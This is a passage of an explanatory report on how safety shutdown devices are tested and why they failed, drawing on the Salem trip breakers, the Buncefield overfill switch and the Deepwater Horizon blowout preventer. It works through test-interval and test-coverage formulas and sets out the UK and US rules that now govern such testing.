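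This last change addressed the fault at Salem most directly. The automatic system would remove voltage from the undervoltage coil and apply voltage to the shunt coil, so neither a jammed undervoltage latch nor a dead shunt supply could by itself keep a breaker closed. According to Houston, more than 70% of known trip breaker failures had started in the undervoltage mechanism. The change did not address the other failures, such as a jammed breaker, because both attachments act on the same trip bar. When the NRC closed a follow-up bulletin from 1985, the last eight facilities had installed the automatic shunt trip or committed to installing it.

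The NRC's task force on Salem proposed going further by adding a diverse shutdown system to Westinghouse reactors. At a meeting in May 1983, whose minutes the NRC published, W. Kerr of its advisory committee on reactor safety asked how this would address the problem. The task force had attributed the failure to poor maintenance and management, and a second system would depend on the same managers and technicians. Kerr also saw no convincing estimate of how reliable existing trip systems were, or how reliable the NRC wanted them to be.

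Diversity can limit the harm from bad maintenance. The shunt attachments were on the same breakers and in the same badly run maintenance programme as the undervoltage attachments, but they worked because their mechanism was simpler and did not rely on the latch that stuck. The undervoltage coil is also energized all the time, and Houston thought the constant heat might contribute to its higher failure rate. If so, the fail-safe design that protected the attachment against a loss of power may also have helped to wear it out.

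US nuclear regulators had worried since the mid-1960s about the wider danger of an "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS), a foreseeable disturbance after which the reactor fails to trip. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* (Minogue, July 1983) recommended a rule, which the Commission adopted in June 1984 as 10 CFR 50.62. The current text, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (eCFR), requires every pressurized water reactor to have equipment that automatically shuts off the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater if the reactor fails to trip. This equipment must be diverse from the trip system, from the sensor output to the final actuation device.

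Plants built by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a diverse scram system. Middle South Utilities' *Compliance with 10CFR50.62* (1988) describes all three functions at the Waterford 3 reactor in Louisiana. Westinghouse plants such as Salem do not need the second scram system, so for them the rule mainly limits the consequences of a failed trip. The automatic shunt trip makes such a failure less likely.

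The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rule "too little, too late" in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, arguing that other measures had already reduced the hazard. The delay is hard to defend, since the regulator and industry had argued through the 1970s with competing studies. The objection that the hazard had already shrunk is weaker, because a diverse system also protects against causes nobody has yet identified. Before 1983, few people would have suggested that the finish of a latch could make both breakers fail.

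### How often to test

After the failures, the company proposed testing each undervoltage attachment monthly and each shunt attachment weekly. Houston, an assistant director at the NRC, compared this proposal with a target unavailability of 0.00003, or one failed trip in about 33,000 demands.

He first treated the two breakers as a single system. Counting Salem as one failure in 250 reactor-years of Westinghouse operation, he used the basic formula λτ/2 to get a test interval of about six days. He then treated the breakers as independent, with 21 individual failures in 220 reactor-years, and got 35 days. With Westinghouse's own failure data, the interval would have been two and a half years, which implies a failure rate about 25 times lower than the one he derived from incident reports.

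Both breakers had just failed together twice, so the assumption of independence was doubtful and the six-day figure fits the events better. But that figure rests on a single failure, and Houston warned that both models "may be grossly oversimplified". With so little data, the calculation could show that the old two-month interval was too long, but not what the right interval was.

Houston nevertheless advised against weekly tests of the shunt attachments because a technician might fail to restore the system properly after a test. Also, while one breaker was being tested, it was replaced by a bypass breaker that received its signal from the same logic channel as the remaining trip breaker. One fault in that channel could then prevent an automatic trip. NRC staff rejected weekly tests because of the additional wear, and the plant settled on monthly tests.

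The trade-off can be put into a formula. Let d be the number of hours for which each test takes the device out of service. As before, λ is the rate of dangerous hidden faults and τ the interval between tests. The average unavailability is then

U = λτ/2 + d/τ.

The first term grows with the interval because faults stay hidden longer. The second shrinks because fewer tests mean less downtime. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

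τ = √(2d/λ).

With one fault per million hours and two hours of downtime per test, the best interval between tests is 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The unavailability is then 0.002, half from hidden faults and half from testing.

Now suppose that each test also causes wear and permanently adds w = 0.0001 to the chance of failing on demand. Over a service life of T hours the device goes through T/τ tests. The damage starts at zero and builds up steadily, so its average over the life is half the final value:

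U = λτ/2 + d/τ + wT/(2τ).

For a ten-year life, T is 87,600 hours and wT/2 is 4.38 hours. Each test is therefore equivalent to 6.38 hours of downtime instead of 2. The best test interval rises to about 3,570 hours, or 149 days, and the lowest achievable unavailability rises to about 0.0036.

| Test interval | Unavailability without wear | Unavailability with wear |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.0120 | 0.0381 |
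| 30 days | 0.0031 | 0.0092 |
| 83 days | 0.0020 | 0.0042 |
| 149 days | 0.0023 | 0.0036 |
| 1 year | 0.0046 | 0.0051 |

The test interval does not need to be exactly optimal. When wear is included, testing a device every 83 days makes its unavailability only about 17% higher than under the best schedule. Intervals far from the best one do more harm, especially if they are too short. Weekly tests raise unavailability to more than ten times its level under the best schedule, and yearly tests raise it to about 1.4 times that level.

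These results depend on the assumed wear and downtime. If a substitute fully covers for the device during each test, testing causes no downtime, and the best interval based on wear alone is about 123 days. Errors in restoring the device after a test disable it for the same share of its life however often people test it. If one test in a thousand leaves it disabled until the next test, that share is a thousandth.

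Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981) had studied test intervals for the NRC before Salem, in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*. After Salem, researchers also measured the harm that tests do. The NRC's *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (1992) covers the subject at book length, and *Including test errors in evaluating surveillance test intervals* applies the approach to steam isolation valves, turbine overspeed protection and emergency diesel generators at boiling water reactors. The approach covers two kinds of harm, wear and accidental reactor trips caused by tests. A test is worthwhile if the risk it removes by finding faults exceeds the risk it adds. In offshore drilling, people have disputed the test intervals of blowout preventers on similar grounds.

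The formula also assumes that a fault persists until a test finds it. The Salem attachments may have stuck only some of the time, since they worked on 20 February and failed on the 22nd. After technicians lubricated the failed devices, nobody could reproduce the failure. Passing a test is weak evidence that a device like this will work the next time. Before the restart, the manufacturer tripped each new attachment 25 times and the plant tripped it another ten, without a failure. An attachment that stuck on 8% of its operations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 35 trips.

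More cycles would give stronger evidence. The NRC asked the company to justify in detail any longer bench trial of fewer than 2,000 cycles. If there were no failures in 2,000 operations, the chance of failure per operation would probably be below about 0.15%. But such a trial wears the device, so it has to use a sample, and the result applies to the installed breakers only if they are equally well made and maintained.

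### Wear from everyday use

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 measures the life in cycles, rather than years, of components that wear out. B10D is the number of cycles by which 10% of components of a given type have failed dangerously. Dividing B10D by the number of cycles a component performs per year gives the number of years after which it should be replaced.

For example, if workers also use an emergency stop button with a B10D of 6,050 to stop the machine at the end of each job, 20 times a day on 250 days a year, they press it 5,000 times a year and it reaches its rated life in about 1.2 years. If they press it only for a monthly test, 20 years of tests add up to 240 presses, or 4% of its rating, and corrosion or a damaged cable will probably become a problem long before mechanical wear does. The wear of 0.0001 per test assumed above is severe by comparison, because it corresponds to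 a B10D of only 1,000.

This calculation leaves out that everyday use also tests a button. If workers press it 20 times a day, somebody notices a failure at the next press. With a strict replacement schedule, such a button could be more reliable than one that nobody has touched for a year. Everyday use also gives operators practice, which those at Salem needed, as the detached switch handle showed.

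But this advantage depends on someone counting the presses and replacing the button in time. Otherwise the button passes its rated life early in the second year, stays in service, and fails more and more often. Everyday use also tests only the parts it exercises. If a button has two contacts for redundancy and one welds shut, the machine still stops at every press, so nobody notices that the backup is gone. Salem's weekly exercises could hide faults in a similar way. A separate switch for routine stops spares the emergency stop most of the wear, and scheduled tests can then cover each of its parts without using up much of its life.

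### Testing and inspection

At US nuclear plants, the operator's own staff carry out these scheduled tests, called surveillance tests. The technical specifications, part of the operating licence, govern what they must test and how often. At many plants the operator may now adjust most test intervals itself, using an approved method that estimates how each change affects the risk of damage to the reactor core.

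The NRC stations resident inspectors at each plant. They watch some tests, read records and follow up on problems, but they can check only a sample of the work. Salem's correspondence from March 1983 names a senior resident inspector, so the plant probably had one during the failures. Even so, the failure of 22 February was missed until a second failure brought in a special team, whose questions uncovered the first within a day. This suggests that someone outside the plant's management could have found it earlier with a routine request for the printout.

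After the restart, if certain measurements on a breaker fell outside their limits, the company had to notify the NRC before making any correction. This rule helps preserve the kind of evidence that lubrication destroyed in February. The table shows the arrangements for Salem's trip breakers, mostly as Dircks set them out. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) dropped the agency's demands for life testing and periodic replacement but kept its demand for regular maintenance.

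| Question | Arrangement for the trip breakers after the restart |
|---|---|
| Who tests the device? | The plant operator's own staff |
| How often? | Before each startup, unless they have done so within the last 24 hours; monthly; and every six months with lubrication and force measurements |
| Who inspects independently? | NRC resident inspectors at the plant, supported by NRC specialists |
| What happens when a test fails? | Staff declare the breaker inoperable and notify the NRC before correcting it; if they cannot restore it within the time the licence allows, they must shut the reactor down |

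## Buncefield fuel depot, 2005: an overfill switch that could not work

Early on 11 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot overflowed with petrol. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The tank's overfill switch could not have worked. Unlike the shutdown breakers at Salem, which had gone without preventive maintenance since their installation, the switch was only 17 months old and was tested periodically.

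Buncefield, in Hemel Hempstead north of London, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the UK. Tank 912 belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, a joint venture of Total and Chevron that Total ran from day to day. The fullest official account of the causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, published in 2011 after the criminal proceedings ended. The Competent Authority is the group of regulators that enforces the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, the British rules for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances.

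### Two protections on one tank

An automatic gauge measured the fuel level, displayed it in the control room and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. An independent high-level switch sat above the highest alarm level. If the fuel reached it, the switch should have sounded a final alarm and automatically closed valves on the incoming pipelines.

Petrol began flowing into the tank at 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the next morning, the displayed level stopped changing while the real level kept rising. The three alarms did not sound because the stuck reading was below their thresholds. The switch did not trip either, and at 05:37 petrol started to spill from vents in the roof.

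The three alarms were set at different levels, but all took their reading from the same gauge, so they failed together when it stuck. With three independent layers of protection, if supervisors missed each alarm on one filling in ten, they would miss all three on only one in a thousand.

The tank filled for two and a half hours without the supervisors realizing it. For most of that time the pipeline's flow rate was 550 cubic metres an hour, which would have added about 1.4 million litres over the whole period, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour, also without the supervisors' knowledge.

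Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed a white vapour cloud and alerted staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. ISO's rule for emergency stops leaves such effects to the designers, and Buncefield's designers had apparently not considered that the button could start the pump while petrol vapour surrounded it.

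### A gauge that stuck about once a week

The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned from maintenance on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes "stowed" the gauge, raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Both restored the reading, but nobody established why the gauge kept sticking.

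Supervisors logged only some of the gauge's faults. Handovers between shifts were short and unpaid, and the handover form covered only one of the three pipelines supplying the depot. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed, and Motherwell's staff did not ask why the depot kept calling them. Each failure looked like a small nuisance that somebody had already fixed, and people get used to such nuisances, as they do to repeated alarms.

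The eight supervisors also used the alarms to control routine filling, each with their own practice. When storage space was short, they sometimes let the fuel rise past the highest of the three alarms. The alarms were intended to warn that filling had gone wrong, but they had become the normal cue to intervene. The supervisors were aware of the risk. Some used a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, and one asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

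One overflow in 102 days corresponds to 3.6 demands a year on the high-level switch. At that rate, a working switch with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 would have allowed about one overflow in 28 years. One event is not enough to establish a rate, but it shows how much the depot's safety depended on a switch that nobody was monitoring.

### The lever and the padlock

The tank had an internal deck that floated on the fuel. When the deck rose high enough, it lifted a weight hanging from the switch. This raised a magnet, which operated an electrical contact and started the shutdown. A check lever on the outside let technicians raise the magnet by hand to test the circuit without filling the tank.

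| Position of the lever | Effect on the switch on Tank 912 |
|---|---|
| Horizontal | Normal operation: a rising deck triggers the shutdown |
| Raised | Test: the circuit responds as if the deck had risen |
| Lowered | Disabled: a rising deck has no effect |

The lever had a lowered position because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, designed the switch to detect low levels as well as high ones, and technicians tested the low-level function by lowering the lever. That position served no purpose on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without the padlock, the lever could drop under its own weight, or a technician could leave it down.

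Motherwell installed the switch without the padlock. Its staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, according to the COMAH Competent Authority. TAV had not explained the padlock's real function, and nobody at the depot knew it.

The misunderstanding went back to TAV's earlier model, in which the lever rested in a notch, so the padlock was little more than a security measure. A redesign in 1996 removed the notch and left the padlock as the only thing holding the lever up, but the instructions still described it as a security device.

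To test the switch, a technician raised its lever, and the alarm sounded. The switch did work at that moment, but when he let go, the lever could fall past the horizontal and disable the switch until the next test, when raising the lever would again produce a pass. Testing more often would not have helped, because each test could disable the switch again and still be recorded as a pass.

The test also could not show whether a rising deck would lift the weight, because the lever moved the magnet directly.

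Different switch contacts would have exposed the fault. TAV intended the magnet in its alarm switches to hold the contacts closed in normal operation, so that moving the lever either way would open them and set off the alarm. Motherwell ordered a version whose contacts changed over only when the magnet rose, so a disabled switch gave the same signal as a working switch on a half-empty tank. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. The pin is a better remedy than a clearer instruction because it works even if the technician has not read the manual.

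A separate safety device cannot be relied on unless staff know it works, and at Buncefield the lever was not the only failure of this kind. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank and did not get a replacement switch until 1 July. The neighbouring Tank 911 ran without a working switch for at least nine months. The supervisors' screen also displayed a red emergency stop button that should have closed the valves beside all the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. A number of supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button. Supervisors could manually stop the pipeline feeding Tank 912 only by telephoning another terminal or using a call point on the neighbouring company's site.

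### How IEC 61511 separates safety from control

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, which include chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps a plant running normally, from the safety instrumented system, which acts when the process becomes dangerous. On Tank 912, the gauge was part of the process control system, and the high-level switch was the sensor for a safety function.

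The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives five reasons for keeping the safety system separate from the control system. Separation reduces the number of faults that affect both. Engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to validate and to protect against cyberattack, and it reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound.

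The sensors, logic, wiring and valves used for shutdown all have to be separate from those used in routine operation, because a fault in any shared part can stop the shutdown from working. The switch at Buncefield was independent of the gauge, but its signal reached the pipeline valves through a programmable controller instead of a direct connection. A fault in that controller could have blocked the shutdown even with the switch's lever in the right position.

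In practice, control and safety systems are separated to different degrees. The 61508 Association describes fully separate systems, systems with a simple data link between them, and integrated systems that share a network but keep separate logic units. Combined systems, the least separated, run control and safety functions in the same logic unit. In 2017, integrated systems were becoming common, but there were still few combined ones.

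### Bypasses, tests and records

The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires a key lock or password on bypass switches and calls for designs that minimize the need for bypasses while the plant is running. It also lists active bypasses among the information the operator's display may need to show. According to the technical website InstrumentationTools, the 2016 second edition adds that operators must put compensating measures in place and know the maximum time a bypass may last. These measures replace the missing protection, for example with other equipment or a person who watches the level and can stop the flow.

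Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, stresses that a bypass cannot stay in place forever. Time spent in bypass adds to the time a safety function is unavailable. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 is equivalent to 88 hours of unavailability a year, so a single 88-hour bypass doubles it. Tank 912 had no working switch for at least 12 weeks in 2004. That gap alone made the switch unavailable for about 0.23 of the year, more than twice the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The lowered lever was later an accidental bypass with no lock, indication, time limit or substitute.

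A proof test therefore has to end by returning the device to service. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* includes this step in the procedure, along with documenting the results and comparing them with earlier ones. InstrumentationTools explains that test records should give the device's condition both "as found" and "as left". The as-found record preserves the kind of evidence that lubrication destroyed at Salem. At Buncefield, the as-left record would have been the critical one, showing that the lever was horizontal and the padlock fitted. Somebody had to confirm this by looking, because repeating the test would have moved the lever again.

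Even a properly completed test can miss faults. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives several reasons. Some components, such as canisters of explosion suppressant, cannot be tested without destroying them. Testing others would endanger workers or require shutting down the plant. A test may also overlook a failed backup channel.

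The standard also calls for records of demands, because a safety function that was adequate for rare demands may be inadequate for frequent ones. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a refinery heater with an automatic shutdown for low gas pressure. The designers expected one demand in about 30 years and chose SIL 1. After budget cuts, the refinery serviced a gas filter yearly instead of quarterly, the filter clogged more often, and the heater tripped five times in five years. The refinery had kept up its proof tests, but Grone calculates that the shutdown now needed SIL 3.

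Grone's result is plausible because thirty times as many demands require thirty times the risk reduction, which moves a function from SIL 1 to SIL 2 or SIL 3, depending on where in the SIL 1 band it started. He works for Schneider Electric, which has a commercial interest in such reviews, but this safety audit exposed a real gap that no proof test could have found.

The second edition requires plants to monitor the rate, causes and outcomes of demands, as well as equipment failures, spurious trips, and failures of compensating measures. At Buncefield, a list of the 14 times the gauge stuck would have been enough to alert staff to the problem.

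### The case for sharing equipment

Separation is expensive because a plant has to buy, test and maintain a second set of sensors, logic and valves, and its staff have to understand both systems. Every additional device can also cause a spurious trip. The shutdown valve on the pipeline feeding Tank 912 was upstream of branches that served other companies, so a false alarm from one tank could have cut off their fuel too. More devices also mean more tests and bypasses, after which someone can forget to return a device to service.

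Sharing information can also improve safety. Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading did not match the filling data, which might have exposed the stuck gauge in time. This check needs no second sensor on the tank, and it does not have to compromise an independent switch, because the control system can compare its own data without being able to affect the switch.

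IEC 61511 permits some sharing of equipment between control and safety systems. Its first edition notes that plants often consider sharing sensors and valves, and calls for analysis to ensure that dangerous failures of the shared equipment are rare enough. If the automatic shutdown on Tank 912 had also relied on the tank's gauge, a gauge that stuck during filling could have both created the need for a shutdown and prevented it. The gauge stuck about once a week, so it could not have met the standard's condition for sharing. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, adds that shared valves in fired heaters must meet the highest safety integrity level (SIL).

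The 61508 Association accepts that running both functions in one logic unit may have advantages in some circumstances, but says it may require significant extra technical and organizational measures. It recommends separate documentation and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers, because one team that designs and maintains both systems can introduce the same mistake into both. Buncefield had this problem even though its gauge and switch were separate devices. One contractor, Motherwell, maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the depot relied on Motherwell's competence for both.

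HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for protection that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less (below SIL 1) to be independent of control "wherever reasonably practicable". This wording allows the cost objection where a failure of the function would have minor consequences. The objection is weak for a large petrol tank, because the consequences of an overflow are severe and level gauges are known to stick.

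### Inspection and the rules for overfill protection

Courts convicted five companies over Buncefield and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. Total's fines came to £2.6 million and Motherwell's to £1,000. The judge blamed slackness and complacency more than cost cutting.

The independent board that investigated the accident recommended that such sites install automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge and built to IEC 61511. Regulators, industry and trade unions then agreed on a common standard, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Operators of all UK sites storing large volumes of petrol committed to upgrading to the improved standards, and the Competent Authority monitors their progress.

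Operators can use layers of protection analysis to decide how reliable the protection must be. The method multiplies the expected frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each independent safeguard fails on demand. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined how fuel sites did this, looking for good practice and areas that needed improvement. An analyst who counts several alarms on one gauge as independent will underestimate the risk.

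HSE's *Discipline guidance* treats IEC 61511, which is not itself law, as relevant good practice for judging whether a site complies with the law. Inspectors also assess safety reports in which operators of the most hazardous sites describe their precautions. At Buncefield, a contractor wrote the safety report, the company's board never scrutinized it, and it described procedures that staff did not follow. Independent audits had checked whether safety systems existed, but not whether anyone used them. Inspectors cannot find a physical fault such as a missing padlock by reading the paperwork alone.

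The table combines HSE's guidance on testing with the first edition's rules for a safety function that has no backup. The regulators in the third row are those the COMAH Competent Authority (2022) lists as its members.

| Question | Arrangement at British major-hazard sites |
|---|---|
| Who tests the device? | The site operator, through its own staff or a contractor |
| How often? | At the interval assumed in the PFD calculation; below SIL 1, at an interval that competent people set |
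| Who inspects independently? | HSE, including its specialists in control and instrumentation, with the environmental regulator for England, Scotland or Wales; the Office for Nuclear Regulation is also a member |
| What happens when a test fails? | The operator repairs the device within the assumed repair time, with temporary measures that reduce the risk by at least as much, or brings the process to a safe state |

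## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: a blowout preventer and its test schedule

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico surged onto the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The blowout preventer on the seabed, the last barrier that could have sealed the well, failed. Staff had tested it every week, but the tests exercised the parts needed for daily drilling, and the hidden faults were in the parts kept for an emergency.

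### Ordinary rams and the blind shear ram

BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig. The weight of the mud in the well normally holds back oil and gas. If fluid still flows in from the rock (a kick), the crew closes part of the blowout preventer, a stack of large hydraulic valves around the drillpipe. The table is based on the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the fullest account of how the device failed.

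| Part | What it does | When crews use it |
|---|---|---|
| Annular preventer | Squeezes a rubber ring around whatever is in the bore, or closes an empty bore | Usually first, after a kick |
| Pipe ram | Seals the space around the drillpipe, but cannot close an empty bore | Ordinary well control |
| Blind shear ram | Cuts the drillpipe and seals the bore | Emergencies |
| Casing shear ram | Cuts thicker pipe, but does not seal | Before the blind shear ram, if the pipe is too thick for it |

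The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares the blind shear ram to a massive pair of scissors. Two blades cut through the pipe as they pass each other, then press into seals on the far side.

This ram had limits that testing its controls would not reveal. It could not cut the thick threaded joints between lengths of pipe, so crews had to position the pipe carefully. It also could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch drillpipe that the rig used for all its drilling before 20 April, so for much of the job it might have failed in an emergency even if its controls had worked perfectly.

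A low-pressure circuit closed the ram when the bore was empty, and a high-pressure circuit drove it through pipe. Each circuit had its own solenoid valve, which opens when current through a coil lifts a plunger. The emergency systems used only the high-pressure circuit, so closing the ram at low pressure did not test the valve needed in an emergency.

### The deadman function and its two pods

An explosion can cut every connection between a rig and its blowout preventer. The preventer had an automatic "deadman" function for this situation, which the crew armed in advance. It would close the blind shear ram if three things failed together: power and communication from the rig, communication between the preventer's two control pods, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Requiring all three failures guards against a spurious trip, which would cut the drillpipe unnecessarily.

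The deadman was only partly fail-safe. Losing the signals triggered it, but it needed stored energy to act. Unlike Salem's control rods, which drop under their own weight, the ram's blades move only if a battery opens a valve and lets pressurized fluid push them.

Either of the two pods, blue or yellow, could fire the deadman alone. Each pod contained two computers, each with its own 9-volt battery, and a 27-volt battery that powered the solenoid valves. Each valve had two coils, one per computer, and a single coil was strong enough to open it. Any one of the four computers should have been able to complete the sequence.

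Missing or disconnected wires had probably made the blue pod falsely register that the rig's power and communication had failed. The pod then drew on its 27-volt battery while monitoring the hydraulic pressure. The battery ran down before the day of the accident, which disabled both of the pod's computers at the same time.

In the yellow pod, a wiring error made the two coils of the high-pressure circuit's valve work against each other. When both received current, their magnetic fields cancelled and the valve stayed shut. But a failing 9-volt battery had left one computer dead, so the other coil could open the valve unopposed. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the deadman probably fired this way, which was the only one left of the four ways to fire it.

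### Why the well stayed open

At about 21:43 the crew closed an annular preventer, but it did not seal, probably because the flow had eroded its rubber. About four minutes later they closed one or more pipe rams, which stopped the flow from the well. Oil and gas already above the preventer kept rising, and the first explosions followed at about 21:49. A crew member then pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have cut the pipe and released the rig, but nothing indicated that it worked. By then the explosions had probably severed the cables and the hydraulic line, and losing both would have triggered the deadman.

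With the pipe ram closed, the pressure around the drillpipe above it was falling, while the inside of the pipe was still at well pressure. No pipe is perfectly straight, and high internal pressure pushes harder on the longer, outer side of any slight curve. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculates that this force could have buckled the pipe and pushed it off centre. Part of it was then out of reach of the shear ram's blades. The shear ram squeezed that part instead of cutting it, punctured the pipe and stopped before it could seal.

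On this account, the ordinary ram had stopped the flow, and the emergency ram started it again minutes later. The two rams were not independent, even though they shared no wiring fault or dead battery, because closing the ordinary ram had put the pipe where the emergency ram could not cut it.

Other investigations disagree about much of this. BP, Transocean, the regulator and two national panels considered whether the deadman worked that night. The ram could instead have closed on 22 April, when responders used a remotely operated vehicle to trigger another automatic function. Video supports that activation but does not rule out an earlier one. The Board rejects Transocean's argument that the blue pod fired successfully and its battery ran down afterwards. Earlier reports attributed the bent pipe to compression from its ends or to the force of the flow. The Board thinks the weight of the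 pipe and equipment above is unlikely to have bent it but cannot exclude this, partly because BP and the preventer's manufacturer, Cameron, did not supply the data it requested.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014) uses results from a second round of examinations, which most other investigations did not have. It says that BP funded this round and that the Board was excluded from it but obtained the results later. The results showed that the test equipment in the first round had energized both coils when examiners tried to energize one, and one when they tried to energize both. Earlier reports had therefore concluded that the miswired valve could open with both coils on.

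The weakest part of the Board's account concerns the yellow pod's battery. When examiners began testing the deadman months later, the ram closed only after a delay, presumably when the battery died, so the battery apparently still had some charge. The Board argues that the cold seabed had already made it too weak on 20 April. The water was near 2°C and the tests took place at about 21°C, but the electronics also produced heat, and court testimony suggests they ran at around 16°C. The Board's explanation is plausible and fits the delayed closing, but nobody measured the battery that night.

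### Testing the parts and testing the whole

In normal operation the rig supplied the pods with electricity and hydraulic fluid, so a weekly test could pass even if the emergency battery was flat. The test also did not check whether the computers would recognize an emergency or whether the high-pressure valve would open. At the time, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required testing of the deadman.

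Even regular use did not expose every fault. Examiners found a second miswired valve in the yellow pod. The valve regulated an annular preventer during normal drilling, yet the rig's daily reports record no problem with that preventer's closing pressure.

Testing each coil separately would also have missed the fault. The miswired high-pressure valve always opened when only one coil had current but, with one exception, stayed shut when both did. In a real emergency with healthy batteries, both coils would have current.

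A test of the whole function can mislead in the opposite way, by passing when some of the parts are faulty. After the accident, examiners ran the yellow pod's deadman sequence three times, and the ram closed each time, despite a miswired valve and a failing battery. Such a test shows that at least one path works on that day, but not how many backups are left. To find both kinds of fault, staff would have to run the full sequence on emergency power, then repeat it with each backup isolated and check every battery under load. Operators who drill the shutdown of AI agents face the same choice between testing parts and testing the whole.

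According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the faults would have caused both pods to fail Cameron's factory acceptance test. This suggests that the faults arose during later work on the pods, although nobody has established when or how. Passing a factory test doesn't show that a device still works after technicians have opened and rewired it.

### Test coverage in numbers

Test coverage is the share of dangerous hidden faults that a given test can reveal. The basic formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), λτ/2, assumes a coverage of 100%. If the coverage is only c, the remaining faults stay hidden until something more thorough finds them, such as a full overhaul. Let T be the number of hours between overhauls. The two groups of faults then add up to

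PFD ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2.

The device in the earlier examples develops one dangerous hidden fault per million hours. If yearly tests reveal 70% of its faults and an overhaul every ten years reveals the rest, the first term is 0.7 × 0.0044, or about 0.003, and the second is 0.3 × 0.044, or about 0.013. The total is about 0.016, or one failure in 62 demands. Yearly tests that revealed every fault would give 0.0044. Imperfect testing therefore moves the device from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though the hardware and the number of tests are the same.

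| Tests and overhauls | Coverage | PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test | 100% | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| Yearly test, overhaul every 10 years | 70% | 0.0162 | SIL 1 |
| Weekly test, overhaul every 10 years | 70% | 0.0132 | SIL 1 |
| Yearly test, overhaul every 5 years | 70% | 0.0096 | SIL 2 |
| Yearly test, overhaul every 10 years | 90% | 0.0083 | SIL 2 |

Testing weekly instead of yearly takes 52 times as many tests but lowers the PFD by less than a fifth, because the extra tests miss the same 30% of faults. Raising the coverage from 70% to 90% roughly halves the PFD without any additional tests. If the tests cause wear, as they did at Salem, the weekly schedule could well be worse than the yearly one.

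The 70% coverage is an assumption, and coverage is hard to estimate because the estimate has to account for every fault the test would miss, including faults nobody has thought of. The formula also assumes that the device works after each overhaul. If one overhaul in a hundred leaves a fault that routine tests cannot reveal, such as a miswired valve, the average PFD rises by 0.01, to about 0.026. This makes the first full test after an overhaul especially valuable.

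### The federal rules today

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) is now the US offshore safety regulator. Its rules for testing blowout preventers (BOPs) are in section 250.737 of Title 30 of the federal regulations. The eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?* gives the text as of 13 August 2026. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a rule in force since 10 August, updated references to industry standards in this and other sections but did not change the test intervals.

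A function test shows that a part moves on command. Operators must function test annular preventers and pipe rams every 7 days and shear rams every 14 days. They must also alternate weekly between the control stations, on a schedule that exercises both pods.

A pressure test shows whether a closed part of the preventer holds back fluid. Operators test first at 250 to 350 pounds per square inch (psi), then at a much higher pressure, and normally hold each pressure for five minutes. They must repeat these tests within 14 days, or within 30 days for blind shear rams. The regulator can require more frequent tests if a preventer performs badly.

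The deadman now has its own tests. Operators must trigger it before they lower the preventer to the seabed, and again during the first test there. They must hold 1,000 psi for five minutes to confirm that the blind shear ram has closed. They must also submit their procedures beforehand, with diagrams of the circuits that a real activation would use, which gives a reviewer a chance to notice if a planned test bypasses part of the emergency path.

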